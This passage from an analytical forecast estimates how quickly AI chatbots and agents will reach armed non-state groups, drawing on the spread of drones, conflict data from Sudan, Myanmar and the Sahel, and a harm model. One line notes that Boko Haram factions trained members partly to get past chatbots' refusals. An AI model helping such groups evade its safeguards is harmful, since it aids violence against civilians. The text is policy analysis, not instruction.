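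For consumer drones, t₁ was about nine years, counted from 2004, when Hezbollah flew a state-supplied drone over Israel. The Islamic State began using consumer drones within two years of the Phantom's release and was using them routinely about two years later. Six non-state actors were launching drone attacks in 2018, and the number doubled about every 15 months from then on. At that rate, the tenth appeared in 2019, two to three years after drone use became routine at Mosul.

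FPV drones spread faster. Hobbyists had raced them for years before armies in Ukraine used them in large numbers in 2023, so t₁ was zero. Mali's separatists attacked with them about a year later. According to European Security & Defence, the US-backed Syrian Democratic Forces and the Türkiye-backed Syrian National Army were also flying them in Syria by the end of December 2024, soon after HTS had used them in its offensive. The drones were reaching new groups before any one group had used them for long. When delays overlap like this, adding them up overstates the total.

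The Islamic State was training ISWAP to use chatbots within about a year of ChatGPT's release, and both Boko Haram factions had AI teams by 2024 or soon after. Nobody knows how many other groups have such teams, so the range for t₄ is a guess.

| Technology | On sale or downloadable (t₁) | First group tries it (t₂) | Routine in that group (t₃) | About ten groups (t₄) | Total, in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
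| Consumer drones | 9 | 1–2 | 2 | 2–3 | 14–16 |
| FPV drones | 0 | 1 | 0–2 | 0–2 | 1–5 |
| Chatbots | 0–1 | 0–1 | 1–2 | 1–4 | 2–8 |
| Agents, hosted account | 0–0.5 | 0–1 | 0.5–2 | 1–3 | 1.5–6.5 |
| Agents, open-weight model on the group's own computer | 1–2 | 0–2 | 0.5–2 | 1–3 | 2.5–9 |

Inside a single war, t₄ can be very short. ACLED counted one drone attack in Colombia in 2023, 38 in 2024 and 149 in 2025, according to The Guardian's *Drones reshape war in Colombia as deaths and injuries mount* (2026). By 2025, almost all the major armed groups there were thought to have militarised drones. Colombia's defence ministry counted more than twice as many attacks that year as ACLED did. In Myanmar, the resistance first used a drone in December 2021, ten months after the coup, and ACLED has since recorded more than 2,100 resistance drone strikes at over 600 places. Some resistance organisations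 specialise in training other groups and supplying them with materials. *The use of uncrewed aerial systems by non-State armed groups* (Estrada Bata and Morais Figueiredo, 2026) attributes the rapid spread in Myanmar to commercial parts, openly available knowledge, improvised production and networks with no central organiser.

The spread of drones to new armed groups may be slowing globally. ACLED's *What's driving conflict today?* (2025) counts 469 non-state groups, including gangs and cartels, that attacked with drones at least once in five years, 58 of them for the first time in 2025. If the other 411 started in the previous four years, that was about 100 a year, so 2025 brought fewer new users than an average earlier year, although ACLED calls the growth since 2020 exponential. A slowdown would be expected once most of the groups that can easily use drones have them. The total of 469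 is hard to reconcile with the figure of 91 users in 2023, which also comes from ACLED data. Perhaps the larger count includes many small groups that the other left out or merged.

Even well-documented dates for a group's first use of a technology can be wrong by months. Serwat (2026), in *Reported drone use in the Niamey airport attack*, describes a January 2026 attack as possibly the first in Niger in which the Islamic State's Sahelian branch used drones. Serwat also notes that some reports mentioned only mortars and rocket-propelled grenades. Dass had dated an armed drone attack by the same branch, also in Niger, to May 2025. An eight-month error matters little for consumer drones, but it is a large part of the delay for chatbots.

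### Dates for agents

This forecast covers the AI agents of November 2026, which can complete some software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Weaker agents will reach armed groups sooner. The weapons cell in Yemen was already using one this year.

Customers can already buy these agents, so t₁ is close to zero for hosted accounts. A chatbot subscription often includes an agent, so t₂ could also be close to zero. By this estimate, a first group would use such agents routinely between mid-2027 and mid-2030, and about ten groups would do so between mid-2028 and mid-2033.

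Groups would take longer to start running open-weight models on their own computers. Open models trail closed ones by about three to eight months, but models small enough for a computer that a group could own and power are probably one to two years behind. Groups also have little reason to switch while hosted services still answer most of their questions. The first routine use would therefore come between mid-2028 and late 2032, and ten groups would follow between mid-2029 and late 2035. Renting a server would bring these dates forward by perhaps a year, but the group would then depend on the rental firm.

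The total delay reaches either end of its range only if every individual delay is short or every one is long. If the delays for hosted agents were independent, and each was equally likely to fall anywhere in its range, the total would be between about 2.7 and 5.3 years nine times out of ten. But the delays are related, since a group with no technician will be slow at every stage, so the full range is safer. Its midpoint is four years, or late 2030.

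If American chip rules made open models lag by three more months, the middle estimate for the open-weight route would rise only from 5.75 years to six, a change much smaller than the uncertainty in the estimate. A measure that made it harder to gain skill, such as the arrest of the Islamic State's trainers, could matter more, because t₃ and t₄ account for most of the total on both routes.

The table omits target-recognition software for drones because no first use by an insurgent group has been confirmed, so there is no starting date to count from. Insurgents will probably get the software already installed in drones from a state sponsor or a seller, so how FPV drones spread is a better guide than how chatbots did.

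### Where the comparison with drones fails

Model files and accounts don't have to be smuggled across a desert, which removes much of the delay that drones faced. Chatbots also take less training to use than drones do. Niccola Milnes, who studies armed groups' drones in the Sahel, told Solano that you can "use AI to teach you how to use AI". Boko Haram's factions did have human teachers, but partly to get past chatbots' refusals, which are not an obstacle to ordinary questions.

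Other differences suggest that agents will spread more slowly than drones. The provider of a hosted agent can watch how customers use it and close an account, which a drone maker cannot do. An agent can also only produce text, software or instructions that somebody has to turn into a physical effect, whereas a drone can damage a vehicle directly.

That last difference also affects imitation, the indirect kind of diffusion that Horowitz described. Armed groups film their drone attacks and publish the videos, so rivals can see what works, and a group that has been bombed by a drone has direct evidence of what drones can do. Don Rassler, a terrorism researcher, told Solano that African extremists' drone skill is "mostly homegrown" and that they can learn about the war in Ukraine from YouTube and Instagram. A video can't show in the same way that a chatbot improved an ambush. Commanders may hear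 of AI from advertisements or allies but will find it hard to tell whether it helped anyone win. This could make t₄ longer for AI than for drones, even though AI is much easier to copy.

The way armed groups adopted drones is a poor guide to when they will first get AI. It is a better guide to how they will organise its use, because groups gave both drones and chatbots to small specialist teams. Distance seems to slow the spread of technology less than it used to. African armed groups took up commercial drones later than those in the Middle East (Daily Maverick, 2025), but the best-documented use of chatbots comes from Nigeria. Goxho (2026) argues that knowledge now spreads from Ukraine to the Sahel faster and further than the Islamic State's methods did.

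### Which groups come first

Chávez and Swed write in *Violent Nonstate Exploitation of Commercial Drones* that groups with greater capacity used drones first, and that around 2013 better commercial products opened the technology to a much wider range of insurgents, cartels and extremists, in every region except Antarctica. *The Empirical Determinants of Violent Nonstate Actor Drone Adoption* compared 998 armed groups from 1995 to 2019 and found that sponsorship by Iran was a significant factor in adoption.

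AI will probably follow the same order. Groups with a state sponsor and their own engineers, such as the Houthis and Hezbollah, have the best chance of using AI agents for technical work and of running large open-weight models on their own servers. They are also the most likely to receive drones that recognise targets. The Rapid Support Forces in Sudan have money, a foreign patron and satellite internet, so access would not limit their use of AI.

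Groups in a foreign network come next. ISWAP and JAS already have AI teams. According to HSToday, Juelich found that AI knowledge moves along the routes that have long carried weapons skills, so other Islamic State branches could get the same training. JNIM has no known AI trainers, but it has income and territory, and Milnes and Lyammouri think that joint operations with Mali's separatists probably sped up its drone programme. AI skills could pass between JNIM and the separatists in the same way.

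Myanmar's resistance has few rich patrons but many young, educated members who already learn from strangers online. It may well use AI agents before wealthier groups do, at least where it has electricity and internet access. Small village militias with no steady income will mostly use AI on phones for translation, advice and editing pictures.

Al-Shabaab shows why such a ranking can fail. It taxes a large territory, and ADF Magazine reports that it is working with the Houthis on drones, yet it had not carried out an armed drone attack by October 2025. A group with the resources to adopt a technology can still leave it unused for years if its leaders are satisfied with their present methods.

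### Attempts, success and severity

Earlier or wider access does not by itself say how much harm would follow. Kempkey and colleagues (August 2026) offer a simple model for catastrophic terrorism:

Expected harm = attempt rate × success rate × severity

Kempkey and colleagues assess how wars outside the great powers, combined with better AI, would affect three factors: how often non-state actors try a catastrophic attack (the attempt rate), the probability that an attempt works (the success rate), and the harm done when it does (severity). They consider skills that spread from war zones, planning with AI, and coordination between groups. The table gives their judgements, first for the near term and then for a future with more advanced AI.

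| Route to harm | More attempts | More success | Greater severity | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skills from war zones | Unlikely, then still unlikely | Likely, then highly likely | Unlikely, then a realistic possibility | Moderate |
| Planning with AI | A realistic possibility, then likely | A realistic possibility, then likely | Unlikely, then a realistic possibility | Moderate |
| Coordination with AI | Unlikely, then a realistic possibility | Unlikely, then a realistic possibility | Unlikely, then a realistic possibility | Low |

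The terms come from a scale that British intelligence analysts use. "Unlikely" means a probability of 25 to 35 per cent, "a realistic possibility" 40 to 50, "likely" 55 to 75 and "highly likely" 80 to 90.

These probabilities concern only whether a factor rises. Kempkey and colleagues acknowledge that success could be highly likely to rise and still rise by just 1 per cent. They also state that every judgement depends on armed groups getting sufficiently capable AI, and that they do not try to forecast when this will happen. If diffusion is slower than they assume, the effects will be later or weaker. The sum of delays estimates when groups will get the AI, but it can be no more certain than its inputs.

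The model needs some adjustment for civil wars. Kempkey and colleagues take the direct harm of these wars as given, but most of the help that armed groups get from chatbots would add to that harm, through ordinary raids and ambushes. Insurgent groups attack all the time, and fighters, ammunition and transport usually limit how often they can do so. Better planning is therefore more likely to raise their success rate than the number of attacks. If AI let a group attack 10 per cent more often and succeed 10 per cent more often, harm would rise by 21 per cent (1.1 × 1.1 = 1.21) at the same severity.

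That calculation assumes the army does not adapt. In a long war, the army will strengthen its bases or change its patrols after a run of defeats, which will erase some of the gain. The authorities have no such chance to adapt to a lone terrorist plot, so the model fits terrorism better than insurgency.

### Whether AI would make civil wars likelier or longer

Schwartz and colleagues argue that drones worsen civil wars in three ways. Cheap air power makes rebellion look more feasible, so more groups may rebel. Foreign governments can intervene at less cost and without risking their own pilots. Constant surveillance makes it hard for either side to advance by surprise, which makes stalemate more likely.

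They name exceptions. A government can use drones to detect a rebellion early. In Nagorno-Karabakh, Azerbaijan won quickly because Armenia had weak defences against drones. In Ethiopia, cheap drones arguably made the government less willing to negotiate, which could also lengthen a war, though not by strengthening the rebels. Kurtz, Lacher and Tull make the conditions more explicit in a policy brief comparing three African countries. They relate the effect of drones to who has them and who can counter them, whether the fighting is regular or irregular, and how open the terrain is. In Mali and Chad, access to drones was lopsided, while in Sudan the two sides competed for it.

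Sudan is the most important case for the argument that drones prolong wars. The army had the only air force when the war began in April 2023, and drones have since reduced that advantage. Arab Center Washington DC's *How Drone Warfare Prolongs Conflicts in South-West Asia and North Africa* argues that a weaker side with enough drones can halt an offensive and turn the conflict into a war of attrition, and cites Sudan as a particularly clear example.

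The drones have made the war deadlier. ACLED counted at least 2,670 people, including fighters, killed by drones in 2025, according to The Independent's *Drones are making Sudan's war even deadlier for civilians* (2026). Drone deaths had risen by 600 per cent in a year and drone attacks by 81 per cent, so each attack killed nearly four times as many people on average. The United Nations confirmed over 2,230 civilian deaths in the war from January to October 2026, more than 1,630 of them in drone strikes, as allAfrica's *Sudan* (2026) reports. In the first half of the year, its investigators documented at least 39 drone strikes on markets and 16 on health facilities. Between 20 October and 4 November, 29 strikes attributed to the Rapid Support Forces hit power and fuel sites in 11 states and caused blackouts far from the front.

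It is harder to show that drones made the war longer, because both sides also had gold, fighters and foreign patrons, any of which could have kept them going. States supplied most of the important drones. ACLED lists Turkey, Russia, Iran and Egypt as the army's suppliers, and networks linked to the United Arab Emirates as the RSF's. Sudan is therefore good evidence of what drones can do in a civil war, but weak evidence of what armed groups can achieve with goods from ordinary markets. Myanmar is closer to a case of armed groups using such goods, and both the rebels and the military there use drones heavily. LSE's *How Myanmar’s War Became the World’s Second Biggest Drone Fight* concludes that drones have shaped the war but have not determined its course by themselves.

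Chatbots and agents will probably have less effect than drones on whether a war starts. A drone gives rebels a kind of force they lacked, but advice and paperwork rarely decide whether a rebellion is feasible. The argument about foreign intervention applies better to chatbots and agents. A sponsor can pay for accounts and teach a group online at very little cost, and this would be harder for outsiders to prove than a weapons delivery.

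AI could lengthen some wars by helping a weak group replace dead specialists and avoid serious mistakes. It could shorten others if governments, which have more resources, can organise themselves to use it. Where an army is as badly run as some of those now fighting insurgents, AI seems more likely to give the rebels a modest advantage at first. Money, foreign support and the loyalty of the population will still affect how long a war lasts much more than AI does.

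### Relief volunteers in Sudan

Civilians use the same products. Sudan's Emergency Response Rooms are a network of more than 700 local groups, with over 26,000 volunteers, that run soup kitchens and arrange medical care. Ali, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible GenAI Use During Active Armed Conflict*, surveyed 89 volunteers and found that 49 (55 per cent) used generative AI in their relief work, 30 did not and 10 were unsure. Of the 15 volunteers they interviewed, nine used it. The share in the whole network is probably lower, because the survey spread through personal contacts and people without internet access were harder to reach.

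The volunteers often turned to AI when the fighting kept them from reaching an expert. One was inspecting the solar panels of a dialysis centre without a measuring tape and did not expect to return. He asked Gemini to assess from photographs whether shadows would fall on the panels, then discussed the answer with the engineer who had installed them. Others used AI to draft reports and organise project proposals.

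Their difficulties resemble those of an armed group. Only 45 per cent of respondents said their internet connection was stable enough, and 42 per cent thought the information they got was usually accurate. Prices and exchange rates could change within a week, so a budget made with AI went out of date before the project began. Ali and colleagues conclude that AI was most useful where its answers were hardest to check.

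The volunteers also faced dangers that a fighter does not. Armed men searched people's phones and could treat a message or a search history as evidence of support for the enemy. One volunteer, who was arrested while working on the front line, recalled that "having a phone was itself a crime". Other volunteers did not enter the names of the people they helped into AI tools. Donors suspected that one team's proposal was entirely AI-written, although the team had used AI only to arrange it. Such doubts can lead donors to stop funding a soup kitchen, a risk that a commander does not face when using AI to write a plan.

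The study does not measure how many people AI helped, so it cannot show whether the benefit outweighs the harm that armed groups do with AI. It does show that AI helps civilians, and that this help depends on safety and an internet connection, both of which armed groups can take away. A control that cuts off Darfur would worsen this imbalance between armed groups and civilians.

### Signs that would change the forecast

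Many of the most useful signs would come from people who already examine the evidence for other reasons, such as soldiers who recover wreckage and companies that investigate accounts.

| Sign | Who could see it | Effect on the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Providers find agents in regular use by armed groups in three different wars | AI companies | Hosted agents are spreading at the fast end of the range |
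| A captured laptop holds a downloaded model and months of work with it | Armies, intelligence agencies | The open-weight route has begun, so t₂ is over |
| Defectors from a group outside the Islamic State's network describe an AI team | Researchers | Chatbots spread without that network's trainers, so t₄ is shorter |
| A recovered drone contains a working image-recognition processor | Armies, weapons investigators | Target recognition has reached the group |
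| A group drops its agents after costly errors | Defectors, providers | t₃ is longer |
| Trainers are arrested and no one replaces them | Police, researchers | t₃ and t₄ are longer for groups that relied on them |
| The best model that runs on a laptop falls further behind | AI evaluators | t₁ is longer for the open-weight route |

One of these signs may already have appeared. In early 2026, Rida Lyammouri, Milnes's co-author, said that armed groups in the Sahel were using offline AI tools to help drones avoid detection and jamming, and to produce training material and press releases. Dutch Caribbean News' *Are ‘low-cost, high-impact’ drones making Sahel fighters tougher to beat?* lists an open model from the French company Mistral among the tools. If a seized computer confirmed this, the open-weight route would be further along than assumed in the table. For now, the claim rests on an analyst's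 statement, and outsiders have not examined the groups' computers.

A lack of reports of AI use should lower the forecast only if someone has looked for it. The table implies that about ten groups will be using chatbots routinely by the end of 2028 or soon after. Interviews like Juelich's with former members of a dozen well-organised groups, in several wars, would be a fair test. If they found only two or three AI teams by then, chatbots would be spreading more slowly than forecast, and the dates for agents should be later too.
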